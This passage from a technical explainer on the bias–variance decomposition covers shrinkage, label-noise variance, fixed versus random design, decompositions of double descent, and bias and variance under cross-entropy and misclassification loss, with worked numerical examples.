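| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The plain mean (c = 1) has no bias. Shrinking it to c = 0.8 adds 0.04 of squared bias but removes 0.09 of variance, which gives the lowest total of any c. A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared weight to the training loss, also shrinks the mean. The w that minimises the sum of (yᵢ − w)² plus λw² is 4/(4 + λ) times the mean, so λ = 1 gives c = 0.8.

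The best amount of shrinkage depends on the constant being estimated and on the number of labels. If the constant were 3, the squared bias at c = 0.8 would be 0.36 and the excess risk 0.52, about twice that of the plain mean. With 100 labels and a constant of 1, the plain mean has an excess risk of 0.01 and the shrunken mean 0.0464, of which 0.04 is squared bias. More labels reduce the variance but not the bias from a fixed c.

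The excess risk in the table is an average over training sets, and the estimator with the lower average can easily have the larger error on a single training set. If the four labels average 0.9, the plain mean has a squared error of 0.01 and the shrunken mean has 0.0784. If they average 2, the errors are 1 and 0.36. With Gaussian noise, the plain mean is closer to 1 in about 57 per cent of samples. Shrinking still gives a lower average error because it helps most when the mean is much too high, where the errors are largest.

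A single trained network has an excess risk but no variance of its own, because bias and variance describe a training procedure, including the size of the training set.

### Predictors that are linear in the labels

For many predictors there is an exact formula for the variance that label noise causes. Suppose the prediction at x is a weighted sum of the n training labels,

f(x) = v₁(x)y₁ + … + vₙ(x)yₙ = v(x)·y,

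where the weights v(x) depend on x and the training inputs but not on the training labels. Keep the training inputs fixed and write each label as yᵢ = f⋆(xᵢ) + εᵢ, with independent errors of mean zero and variance σ². The average prediction is the sum of vᵢ(x)f⋆(xᵢ), so each prediction differs from it by the sum of vᵢ(x)εᵢ. Squaring this sum gives the products vᵢvⱼεᵢεⱼ. Those with i ≠ j average to zero because the errors are independent, and those with i = j average to σ²vᵢ². The variance from label noise is therefore

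σ² (v₁(x)² + … + vₙ(x)²) = σ²‖v(x)‖²,

or σ² times the squared length of v(x). Averaging over training inputs and test inputs gives σ²E[‖v(X)‖²].

In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) use this quantity as a lower bound on the expected excess risk, which is at least σ²E[‖v(X)‖²] if the label variance is at least σ² at every input. The excess risk can be higher because of bias and because f also varies with the training inputs. For these predictors, zero-mean label noise adds variance but no bias, because the errors εᵢ cancel out of the average prediction.

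In the shrinkage example every weight is c/4, so the squared length is 4 × c²/16 = c²/4, as before. A predictor that averages the k nearest training labels has k weights of 1/k, so its label-noise variance is σ²/k. The formula requires independent label errors. If one person had copied a single faulty measurement four times, all four labels in the shrinkage example would have the same error, and the variance of their mean would be 1, four times the formula's value.

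When a line is drawn through two training points, at x = 0 and x = 1, the variance of its prediction depends on the input. The prediction is (1 − x)y₀ + x·y₁. Halfway between the points the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the variance is 0.5σ². At either training point the variance is σ², because the line passes through that noisy label. At x = 2 the weights are −1 and 2, and the variance is 5σ². The line fits both training labels exactly, yet its variance differs across these inputs, so exact fitting does not determine the variance at a new input.

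Interpolation determines the variance at the training inputs. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) proves that, at a training input, every interpolating predictor of this kind puts weight 1 on that point's own label and 0 on all the others, because the weights cannot depend on the labels and no other weights reproduce yᵢ for every possible set of labels. The squared length of the weight vector is therefore 1 at every training input, however the predictor behaves elsewhere.

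Ordinary linear regression shows why people came to expect variance to grow with model size. With p weights and n > p training examples, the squared length of v averages p/n over the training inputs, so each extra weight adds σ²/n to the average variance at those inputs. With 1,000 examples, going from 10 weights to 100 raises that variance from 0.01σ² to 0.1σ². At p = n the regression interpolates, and the average squared length reaches 1 and stays there as p increases further.

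Several methods fit the form v(x)·y:

- **Ridge regression.** Let X be the matrix with one training input per row. The fitted weights are (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, so v(x) = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x. Raising λ shortens v(x), which lowers the variance and usually adds bias.
- **Kernel regression.** A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. Let K be the matrix of similarities between training inputs and k(x) the list of similarities between x and each of them. Then v(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x). Haas and colleagues also cover kernel predictors trained by gradient descent with tiny steps from a zero start. Stopping early changes v(x), but the labels still do not enter it.
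- **Networks close to their starting weights.** If training moves the weights w only a little from their start w₀, the output is roughly f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀), where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. This is linear in the weights, though not in x, so training amounts to kernel regression with the kernel g(x)·g(x′), known as the neural tangent kernel. According to Haas and colleagues, infinitely wide networks behave this way under suitable scaling, apart from minor modifications.

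Real networks satisfy the last condition only approximately. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) points out that in practice the tangent kernel changes during training in a way that depends on the labels. The prediction of a network trained on squared error may still be written as a weighted sum of labels, but the weights in that sum then depend on the labels, so the derivation above no longer holds.

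The formula σ²‖v‖² can be badly wrong when the weights v depend on the labels. Suppose a predictor outputs the largest of four labels that have the same true value and independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The weight vector v has a 1 for the largest label and 0 for the rest, so ‖v‖² is always 1 and the formula gives a variance of 1. The true variance is about 0.49. The prediction is also about 1.03 too high on average, so zero-mean noise has created bias. The error in a network need not be this large, but the formula describes the linear approximation, and its accuracy for a given network has to be measured.

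### What Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat found

Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They reasoned that a machine flexible enough to approximate many functions must be sensitive to the particular examples it sees, so it needs a very large training set. They expected a network's bias to fall and its variance to rise as the number of hidden units grew.

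They first tested this on an artificial problem for which they knew f⋆ exactly. The inputs were points in a rectangle, and the class depended on whether a point lay above or below a sine curve. In a second version, they moved each point to a random spot within distance 1 before determining its class, which made the labels near the curve unpredictable. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 100 different training sets of 100 examples each, and computed the squared bias and variance of the outputs.

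The best network for the predictable labels had 15 hidden units, the largest number tried, while the best for the noisy labels had one. Similarly, a nearest-neighbour predictor did best when it averaged two or three neighbours without noise and eight or nine with it. This is consistent with the σ²/k formula, since noisier labels make it worth accepting more bias to average more neighbours.

The second problem was recognising handwritten digits in 16 by 16 pixel images, where each pixel was flipped with probability 0.2. The labels were correct, so the noise was in the inputs. Each training set had 200 digits, and Geman and colleagues usually trained 50 networks for each width. They did not know f⋆, so they used the digit's true class instead, which is reasonable when people can still read most of the digits.

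Nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors showed a clear trade-off between bias and variance on the digits, with a U-shaped total error. The networks did not, because although their bias fell with width, their variance rose and then dipped among the widest networks. Geman and colleagues still considered the basic trend to be as expected. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and perhaps to early stopping, since they had chosen the number of training steps that gave the lowest total error at each width.

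That explanation was plausible, because early stopping does hold variance down, and the point for the widest network, with 24 hidden units, rested on only 10 runs. But when Neal re-read the published curves, he found the variance falling over roughly the last two thirds of the range of widths. He also found it falling in the artificial problem with predictable labels, among networks of only 7 to 15 hidden units. Adlam and Pennington describe the dip as early evidence of double descent, in which test error rises near the point where the network can first fit every training label and then falls again.

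A rough count supports their reading. With eight hidden units, the digit network had 2,146 weights to fit 2,000 numbers, ten outputs for each of 200 digits. At most of the widths Geman and colleagues tried, the network might therefore have been able to fit the data exactly with longer training. Later measurements, including those by Neal and colleagues, found that bias and variance both fell as networks widened, with or without early stopping.

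The identity allows squared bias and variance to fall together, because the total error need not stay constant when the width changes. In the shrinkage example, moving c from 1.2 to 1 lowers the squared bias from 0.04 to 0 and the variance from 0.36 to 0.25. Whether there is a trade-off depends on the family of predictors and the range considered, so it has to be measured or proved. When Geman and colleagues derived the split, they wrote that there is "often" a trade-off, but a few pages later they stated it without the qualifier.

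They concluded from the general claim that tasks such as recognising objects in real scenes would need too many examples to learn from scratch, so designers would have to build in the right biases. To demonstrate this, they returned to the digits without the pixel noise. A nearest-neighbour predictor that compared images pixel by pixel did about as well as the best network. When they replaced the pixel comparison with a measure of how far one digit must be deformed to match another, the predictor's error fell well below both earlier results.

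## Which sources of randomness the variance counts

The bias–variance identity holds whether or not the repeated trainings redraw the initial weights, but the sizes of the bias and the variance depend on that choice. A trained network's prediction is a function of the training inputs X, the label noise ε and the random initial weights P, and researchers have averaged over different combinations of these. As a result, one group finds that bias peaks at the width where interpolation becomes possible, while another finds that it falls steadily, and two groups can attribute the same rise in error to different causes. Knowing what each group averaged over resolves most of these disagreements.

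### Fixed and random design

*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of repeating the training. In random design, each repetition draws new training inputs and new labels. In fixed design, the training inputs stay the same and only their labels change. The test input is new in both.

Suppose the Bayes predictor is f⋆(x) = x and the test input is 0. The training set is one example, whose input x₁ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The predictor outputs that example's label, x₁ + ε, where ε has variance 0.5. In random design, the average prediction over both the input and the noise is 0, which is correct, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. In fixed design, the average is over the noise alone, so it is x₁. This is off by 1 for either input, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is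 0.5. The expected excess risk is 1.5 in both cases.

The same thing happens in general. Let f̄_X be the average prediction over label noise alone, for one particular set of training inputs. Then

E[(f̄_X − f⋆)²] = (f̄ − f⋆)² + Var(f̄_X),

E[(f − f̄)²] = E[(f − f̄_X)²] + Var(f̄_X).

The first line starts with the fixed-design squared bias, averaged over training inputs, and the second starts with the random-design variance. Var(f̄_X) measures how much the prediction varies with the training inputs. Fixed design counts it as bias and random design counts it as variance, so both totals include it. Because Var(f̄_X) cannot be negative, the averaged fixed-design squared bias is never smaller than the random-design squared bias.

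Fixed design isolates the effect of label noise. The formula σ²‖v(x)‖² for predictors that are linear in the labels is a fixed-design variance, and it is zero when the labels are clean. However, the bias then includes error from an unlucky draw of training inputs, which more data would reduce. Earlier theory by Mei and Montanari and by Hastie and colleagues had found a peak in the bias as well as in the variance, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the bias of real networks fell steadily with width. Yang and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that the earlier theory used fixed design, while they measured random-design bias. They also point out that fixed design needs several independent labels for every training input, and most datasets have only one.

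### When the test inputs are fixed too

Statisticians often use "fixed design" in a stricter sense. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, define a "Fixed-X" setting in which the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, but with newly drawn labels. They call this arguably the predominant view of regression. Their "Random-X" setting has new test inputs, but they still compute bias and variance with the training inputs held fixed and average afterwards. Yang and colleagues would therefore call Random-X a fixed design.

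The variance can depend strongly on the choice of test inputs. For least-squares regression with p weights and n examples, the variance is σ²p/n at the training inputs, but σ²p/(n − p − 1) at new inputs if the inputs are Gaussian. With 100 examples and 50 weights, the variance is 0.5σ² at the training inputs and 1.02σ² at new ones. With 90 weights, it is 0.9σ² at the training inputs and 10σ² at new ones.

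Curth (2024) argues in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that this is one reason statisticians were slow to notice double descent. At the training inputs, every interpolating predictor has the same expected error on fresh labels, the 2σ² derived earlier, so width has no effect on it and no second descent can appear. At new inputs, even a nearest-neighbour average can break the textbook trade-off between bias and variance. In a simulation with 100 training examples and five input variables, Curth found that going from one neighbour to about ten lowered both. A single nearest neighbour has no bias at a training input, because it is the point itself, but at a new input it can be some distance away, which can introduce bias.

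### The law of total variance

Even when everyone counts all the randomness as variance, they may divide it between the sources differently. The usual tool is the law of total variance. For a prediction f and a source of randomness p,

Var(f) = Var(E[f | p]) + E[Var(f | p)].

The first term is the variance due to p, which measures how much the average prediction changes with p. The second is the variance that remains when p is held fixed.

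Suppose a toy model's prediction is f = p·ε, where p and ε are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Here p represents the random initialization and ε represents a label error, so the initialization determines whether the error pushes the prediction up or down. The variance of f is 1.

If we condition on p, the average of p·ε is 0 whether p is +1 or −1, so p alone explains none of the variance, and the whole variance of 1 seems to come from the label noise ε. If we condition on ε instead, the whole variance seems to come from the initialization p. Both calculations are correct, but the variance left after conditioning on one source includes both the other source's effect and the interaction between the two.

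Neal and colleagues used the law of total variance to split the variance of real networks into two terms. "Variance due to sampling" is the variance, across training sets, of the prediction averaged over infinitely many random initializations. "Variance due to optimization" is the remainder, the variance across initializations for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. They estimated both terms by training 100 networks at each width, with ten random seeds for each source. They noted that this is only one of several possible splits.

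### The symmetric decomposition

Adlam and Pennington avoid the choice of order by giving the joint effects terms of their own. Their decomposition has one term V_s for every non-empty set s of sources. The terms follow from a subset-sum rule: for any set S of sources,

Var(E[f | sources in S]) = the sum of V_s over all non-empty subsets s of S.

With two sources, the start P and the training data D, the rule gives

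V_P = Var(E[f | P]), V_D = Var(E[f | D]), V_PD = Var(f) − V_P − V_D.

V_PD is the interaction term, the variance that the initialization and the data explain together beyond what each explains alone. In the toy example, V_p and V_ε are both zero and V_PD is 1.

The prediction f = 2p + ε + 3pε has V_p = 4, V_ε = 1 and an interaction of 9. Conditioning on p first attributes 4 to the initialization and 10 to the label noise, while conditioning on ε first attributes 13 to the initialization and 1 to the noise. Either way, the interaction is counted with the source conditioned on second.

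There is a concrete way to see what the interaction measures. Train four networks, combining each of two starts P and P′ with each of two training sets D and D′, and compute

f(P, D) − f(P′, D) − f(P, D′) + f(P′, D′).

Changing the initialization may shift the prediction by different amounts on two independently drawn training sets. When the sources of randomness are independent, V_PD is a quarter of the mean square of the difference between these shifts, so it cannot be negative. The difference is always zero if the shift does not depend on the data. Adlam and Pennington proved that all the terms are non-negative for any number of sources, and that no other split treats the sources symmetrically and satisfies the subset-sum rule.

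Separating the data into inputs X and label noise ε gives seven terms. The rule handles pairs as before, so V_Pε = Var(E[f | P, ε]) − V_P − V_ε. The three-way term V_PXε is the total variance minus the other six. In this notation, a fixed design that also holds the start fixed has

squared bias = B + V_P + V_X + V_PX,

variance = V_ε + V_Pε + V_Xε + V_PXε,

where B is the squared bias when the average runs over everything.

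Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, arrived at the same decomposition at almost the same time. They took it from analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard statistical method for separating the effects of several factors.

### What causes the double-descent peak

Adlam and Pennington calculated every term for a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while the output weights are trained. The start P is the set of hidden weights. The inputs are Gaussian, the true label is a linear function of the input, and the training labels have added noise. Ridge regression fits the output weights, so there is no batch order. The number of training examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden units all grow to infinity at fixed ratios, which makes exact formulas possible.

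Their main example has 16 training examples per input dimension, a tanh nonlinearity, a ridge penalty of zero, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, so σ² = 0.01 for a signal of variance 1. The model can interpolate once it has as many hidden units as training examples. With these settings, their formulas give the following excess risks, measured on noiseless test labels.

| Hidden units per training example | Excess risk with clean training labels | Added by label noise | Total |
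|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.001 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| 0.99 | 0.501 | 0.990 | 1.491 |
| 1.25 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

As width increases, the totals fall, rise to a peak at one hidden unit per example, where the formulas diverge, and fall again. The bias does not contribute to the peak. B is 0.009 at the narrowest width in the table, about 0.0001 at half a unit per example, and constant at less than 0.00003 beyond the interpolation point. V_P, V_X and V_Xε also stay finite. Adlam and Pennington proved that only two terms diverge: V_PX, the interaction between the initialization and the sampled inputs, and V_PXε, the three-way interaction that also involves label noise.

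V_PX does not depend on the noise, so the peak appears even with clean labels. V_PXε is proportional to σ², so noisier labels make the peak higher. In this example the noise roughly triples the height of the peak, although the noise variance is only a hundredth of the signal variance.

A simple formula explains why clean labels are not enough to prevent the peak. Let r be the number of hidden units per training example, and let b be the error that would remain if the same hidden units had unlimited training data. For r below 1, the formulas of Adlam and Pennington reduce to

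excess risk = (b + σ²r)/(1 − r).

Random tanh units cannot represent the linear target exactly, and b measures the part they miss. Near r = 1, b and σ² have the same effect on the risk, so the misfit behaves like additional label noise. At the interpolation point b is about 0.005, half of σ². *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the same intuition for a similar model with rectified linear units, where the network overfits both the random label noise and a "deterministic noise" that comes from the nonlinearity.

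The division by 1 − r reflects how hard the fit is. With almost as many output weights as training labels, there is nearly only one way to fit the data. Some combinations of hidden units barely vary across the training inputs, so matching small discrepancies requires huge weights on them. At a new input such a combination may be large, and the prediction is then far off. With many more hidden units there are many exact fits, and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty converges to the one with the smallest weights.

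The troublesome combinations depend on both the hidden weights and the training inputs, so it is unsurprising that the two interact. Why the interaction is so much larger than the separate effects is less obvious. Lin and Dobriban also found that the interaction dominates in a two-layer linear network with a random orthogonal first layer, and wrote that they did not fully understand it.

V_ε and V_Pε are both zero in this model, so label noise has no effect of its own. For tanh, this is because replacing a training input by its negative changes the sign of all its hidden units' outputs, and therefore of the weight that its label receives in the prediction. Gaussian inputs are as likely as their negatives, so a given label error raises the prediction as often as it lowers it. The sampled input plays the role that p has in the toy example.

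The random initialization matters here because the model has random features. Ordinary linear regression has no random initialization, yet with noisy labels its variance still grows without bound as the number of weights approaches the number of examples, as we saw from the factor p/(n − p − 1). There, the interaction between inputs and label noise diverges. Adlam and Pennington's result therefore explains the peak for networks with frozen hidden weights and squared error, and other double-descent curves may have different causes.

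### Why averaging removes the peak

An interaction disappears if we average over either of its sources. In the toy example, the average of p·ε over K independent values of p has variance 1/K, and averaging over K values of ε does the same. Adlam and Pennington worked out the general case, which averages networks trained from each of k_P starts on each of k_D independent training sets. V_P shrinks by a factor of k_P, the terms that involve only the data (V_X, V_ε and V_Xε) by k_D, and every interaction between start and data by k_P·k_D. The bias does not change.

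At 0.99 hidden units per example, averaging ten networks with different initializations and the same training data reduces the excess risk from 1.49 for a single network to 0.15. Averaging ten networks with the same initialization and independent training sets also gives about 0.15. Simulations by Adlam and Pennington, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, agreed with their predictions for both kinds of averaging.

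The two methods differ away from the peak. At 0.1 hidden units per example, V_P is 0.087 of the total 0.109, because a narrow network depends heavily on which few random features it gets. More starts therefore help far more than more training sets. For wide networks, V_P is almost zero, and more training sets are the better use of computing time.

The formulas for k_D assume independent, full-size training sets, but engineers often have only one dataset. If they resample it, the copies share examples. If they divide it into parts, each network has fewer examples and reaches its interpolation point at a smaller width.

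A suitable ridge penalty has a similar effect to averaging. Lin and Dobriban found that, with a small fixed penalty, the interaction between inputs and initialization dominated the variance. With the best penalty for each problem size, this interaction became small compared with the separate effects of the two sources. The bias rose slightly but the variance fell a great deal, so the test error no longer peaked.

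d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the effect of averaging on networks in which every layer learns. They trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 images, reduced to ten numbers each, to predict whether the class number was odd or even, and averaged 20 starts. When a rescaling trick kept the weights close to their starting values, the average had a roughly flat error beyond the interpolation point, as in the random-feature model. When the weights could move further, the average did best near the interpolation point and got worse as width increased. So averaging removed the peak in both cases, but the random-feature theory did not predict the rest of the curve once the networks learned their own features.

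### The same variance under four splits

Near the interpolation point, the order of conditioning greatly changes how much variance is attributed to each source. At 0.99 hidden units per example, the total variance of 1.491 divides as follows.

| Split | Start | Data or inputs | Label noise | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and colleagues: condition on the data | 1.490 | 0.001 | counted in data | not separate |
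| Reverse order: condition on the start | 0.005 | 1.486 | counted in data | not separate |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues: noise, then start, then inputs | 0.501 | 0.000 | 0.990 | not separate |
| Adlam and Pennington: symmetric | 0.005 | 0.001 | counted in data | 1.485 |

Although both rows describe the same networks, a reader would conclude from the first that double descent comes from optimisation, and from the second that it comes from data sampling.

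D'Ascoli and colleagues first compute the variance over label noise with everything else fixed, then the variance over initialisations of what remains, and finally the variance over training inputs. They concluded that noise and initialisation cause the peak. In the symmetric terms, their noise variance is V_ε + V_Pε + V_Xε + V_PXε and their initialisation variance is V_P + V_PX, so each contains exactly one of the diverging interactions. Adlam and Pennington object to these names because averaging over initialisations removes the divergence in the "noise variance", and averaging over training sets removes the one in the "initialisation variance".

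The sums agree, so the objection is about interpretation. d'Ascoli and colleagues were right that the error beyond the interpolation point falls because these two quantities fall, and their formulas correctly predicted the benefit of averaging over initializations. They also correctly explained that Mei and Montanari had found a diverging bias because it included the variance from initialization. But their split has no separate term for the interaction, so it cannot show that averaging over training sets would work too.

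The ordered splits remain useful when the order matches a real decision. Suppose an engineer has one training set and wants to know how much an ensemble of many starts could help. Such an ensemble removes exactly what Neal and colleagues call "variance due to optimization", including the interactions, and leaves their "variance due to sampling". *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) leaves the dataset out of the split because it studies the variance from having a finite number of random features. Its "bias" therefore includes the error caused by the particular training set, as well as the intrinsic noise σ². This "bias" is much larger than B in the table's example, and comparing it with a random-design bias from another paper would be a mistake.

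## Bias and variance for classification losses

Engineers usually train classification networks to minimise cross-entropy, then judge them by misclassification error. Here the bias is the loss between the Bayes predictor and a central prediction over repeated trainings, and the variance is the average loss between that central prediction and a single network's prediction. Cross-entropy splits exactly into noise, bias and variance, as squared error does, but only if the central prediction is a geometric mean. Misclassification error has no such split, and extra variance sometimes lowers it.

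### Cross-entropy

A classification network outputs a probability for each class. The cross-entropy loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the label that actually occurred. It is 0.105 when q = 0.9 and 2.303 when q = 0.1. Let p₁, p₂, … be the class probabilities of the test label at some input, and q₁, q₂, … the network's outputs there. The expected loss is

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ).

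The term −Σ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy of the label, H(p), which does not depend on the network. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q), which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The Bayes predictor is therefore p, the Bayes risk is the average entropy, and the excess risk is the average of D(p‖q).

Now suppose we train the network many times. The central prediction q̄ is the probability vector with the smallest average divergence D(q̄‖q) to the trained networks. The same rule gives the ordinary mean under squared error, but under cross-entropy it gives

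q̄ₖ = exp(E[ln qₖ]) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(E[ln qₖ]).

This is the normalised geometric mean of the networks' probabilities, found by averaging their logarithms, exponentiating, and dividing by Z so that the results sum to one. With two classes, this is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

Adding and subtracting terms in q̄ gives

E[D(p‖q)] = D(p‖q̄) + E[D(q̄‖q)] + Σ (pₖ − q̄ₖ)(ln q̄ₖ − E[ln qₖ]).

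By the definition of q̄, the last bracket equals −ln Z for every class. The last sum is therefore −ln Z times Σ(pₖ − q̄ₖ), which is zero because p and q̄ both sum to one. If the test label is independent of the trained network, as before, we get

expected cross-entropy = H(p) + D(p‖q̄) + E[D(q̄‖q)],

or intrinsic noise + bias + variance. The variance also equals −ln Z, so we can compute it without any labels.

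Suppose an input's true label is certain to be positive and the flip rate is 0.2, so the observed label is positive with probability 0.8. Half of all training runs produce a network that gives the positive class a probability of 0.9, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.6. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.735 for the positive class and √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2 for the negative class. They sum to Z = 0.935, so the central prediction for the positive class is 0.735/0.935 = 0.786.

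| Term | Central prediction 0.786 (geometric) | Central prediction 0.75 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic noise | 0.5004 | 0.5004 |
| Bias | 0.0006 | 0.0070 |
| Variance | 0.0674 | 0.0711 |
| Sum | 0.5684 | 0.5785 |

The network that outputs 0.9 has an expected loss of −0.8 ln 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.5448, and the one that outputs 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.5919. Their average is 0.5684, which matches the total in the geometric column. The total for the arithmetic mean is 0.0101 too high because its cross term is not zero.

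If we measure the same two networks on true labels, the noise is 0, the bias is −ln 0.786 = 0.2407 and the variance is still 0.0674, for a total of 0.3081. The networks are almost unbiased for the observed labels but clearly biased for the true ones, because the flips moved the Bayes predictor from 1 to 0.8.

Averaging the networks' logits, the scores that the last layer converts into probabilities, gives the geometric mean, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. The expected loss of a very large ensemble that averages logits is therefore noise plus bias, which is lower than a single network's expected loss by exactly the variance. In the example, the loss falls from 0.5684 to 0.5010.

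Averaging logits is not always the best way to build an ensemble. With observed-label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the geometric mean of the two networks' predictions has a loss of 0.501 and the arithmetic mean 0.507. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the losses are 0.631 and 0.617, so the arithmetic mean does better. Wood and colleagues require the geometric mean for the bias-variance split but don't claim that it predicts better.

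We can also divide this variance between sources of randomness, as with squared error. Suppose two random starts give outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 with one training set, and the same two starts give 0.5 and 0.2 with another. The variance over all four networks is 0.177. Of this, 0.060 is the average variance between starts on the same training set, and 0.117 is the variance between the central predictions of the two training sets. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves the general law behind this calculation. For squared error, that law reduces to the law of total variance.

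### Misclassification error

The misclassification loss compares classes, so the central prediction must also be a class. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Domingos, 2000) uses the same rule as above, choosing the prediction with the smallest average loss to the trained networks. For misclassification, this is the class that the networks predict most often, called the main prediction. The bias B is 0 if the main prediction is the Bayes class and 1 otherwise. The variance V is the probability that a network's prediction differs from the main prediction, and the noise N is the probability that the test label differs from the Bayes class.

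The noise N, bias B and variance V do not sum to the error. Suppose that there are two classes, that N = 0.2, and that 40 per cent of training runs pick the Bayes class. The main prediction is then the other class, so B = 1 and V = 0.4. The sum is 1.6, which cannot be a probability.

Domingos's formula for two classes puts a coefficient on the noise and another on the variance:

expected error = c₁N + B + c₂V.

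Here c₁ = 2a − 1, where a is the probability that training produces a network that picks the Bayes class. The coefficient c₂ is 1 if the main prediction is the Bayes class and −1 otherwise.

The formula takes only two steps to derive. A network that picks the Bayes class errs with probability N. With two classes, a network that picks the other class errs whenever the label agrees with the Bayes class, which has probability 1 − N. The expected error is therefore

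aN + (1 − a)(1 − N) = (2a − 1)N + (1 − a).

The remaining term, 1 − a, is the probability of not predicting the Bayes class. It equals V when the main prediction is the Bayes class, and 1 − V when the main prediction is the other class.

| Share of trainings that pick the Bayes class | c₁N | B | c₂V | Error on observed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.56 |

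Direct calculation gives the same values, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the true label is certain and labels are flipped at rate 0.2, the Bayes error on observed labels is 0.2, so the excess in the 70 per cent case is 0.38 − 0.2 = 0.18. This equals the excess of 0.3 on true labels times the earlier factor 1 − 2ρ = 0.6.

In the 40 per cent case, more variance would lower the error. If half the training runs picked the Bayes class, V would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and the error would fall from 0.56 to 0.5. When most networks make the same mistake, a less stable training procedure makes some of them right by accident. Domingos suggested that this helps explain why unstable methods such as decision trees classify well even with little data.

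For the same reason, majority voting can increase the error. If three independently trained networks each pick the Bayes class 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote raises the error from 0.56 to 0.59, and the error approaches 0.8 as more voters are added. If each picks it 70 per cent of the time, the vote reduces the error from 0.38 to 0.33. Averaging logits never increases the expected cross-entropy, because the variance in that split always adds to the loss.

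The noise coefficient also changes sign when fewer than half of the training runs pick the Bayes class. If we raise N from 0.2 to 0.3 in the 40 per cent case, the observed error falls from 0.56 to 0.54. If the noise consists of flipped labels, the error on true labels is 0.6 in both cases, so Domingos's conclusion that a high noise level can in principle help performance then applies only to the measured error. The calculation also assumes the networks stay the same, but noisier training labels would usually make them worse.

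#### Averages over a dataset

The sign of c₂ complicates averaging over inputs. Suppose a dataset has noiseless labels, and the networks are unbiased on half of its inputs and biased on the other half.

- In case A, V is 0.4 on the unbiased inputs and 0 on the biased ones. The errors are 0.4 and 1, so the average error is 0.7.
- In case B, V is 0 on the unbiased inputs and 0.4 on the biased ones. The errors are 0 and 0.6, so the average error is 0.3.

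Cases A and B both have an average bias of 0.5 and an average variance of 0.2, so these averages do not determine the error. Domingos therefore reported the "net variance", which adds the variance on unbiased inputs and subtracts it on biased ones. The net variance is 0.2 in case A and −0.2 in case B.

With more than two classes, variance on a biased input helps less, because a network that departs from the main prediction may choose another wrong class. Suppose that 50 per cent of networks choose one wrong class, 30 per cent choose the Bayes class and 20 per cent choose a third class. The variance is 0.5, but the error with noiseless labels is 0.7, because only 30 per cent of networks are right. Of the networks that depart from the main prediction, 60 per cent choose the Bayes class, and c₂ in Domingos's general formula is minus this share, or −0.6.

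The main prediction is also unstable when the networks are nearly evenly divided, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives this as a reason to avoid it. If the share of two-class networks that pick the Bayes class falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the error on true labels rises by 0.02, but B jumps from 0 to 1. Estimates from a few trainings have the same problem. When the true share is 0.6, the majority of 11 networks picks the wrong class about a quarter of the time, making the estimated bias 1 instead of 0.

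#### Rival definitions

Other researchers chose definitions that keep the sum simple but lose some other property. In *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996), Kohavi and Wolpert represent each class by a vector with a single 1 and take half the squared distance between label and prediction. This equals the misclassification loss, so the squared-error split applies and the variance is never negative. With a flip rate of 0.2 and networks that pick the Bayes class 70 per cent of the time, the noise is 0.16, the bias 0.01 and the variance 0.21, which add up to 0.38.

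But the Bayes classifier then has a bias of 0.04, because it always outputs (1, 0) while the average label is (0.8, 0.2). The noise of 0.16 also differs from the Bayes error of 0.2. Domingos objected to this non-zero bias in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, the conference version of the theory.

James and Hastie (1997) kept the main prediction but measured its effect on the error. Their bias effect is the error of the main prediction minus the Bayes error, and their variance effect is the average error of a single network minus the error of the main prediction. In the 40 per cent case these are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.56 − 0.8 = −0.24. Adding the noise of 0.2 gives the average error of 0.56. The three terms sum to the average error for any loss because the intermediate terms cancel, but the variance effect depends on the labels and can be negative. Wood and colleagues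 proved a matching result for ensembles. Under misclassification error, the gain from the ensemble depends on the labels however the networks are combined.

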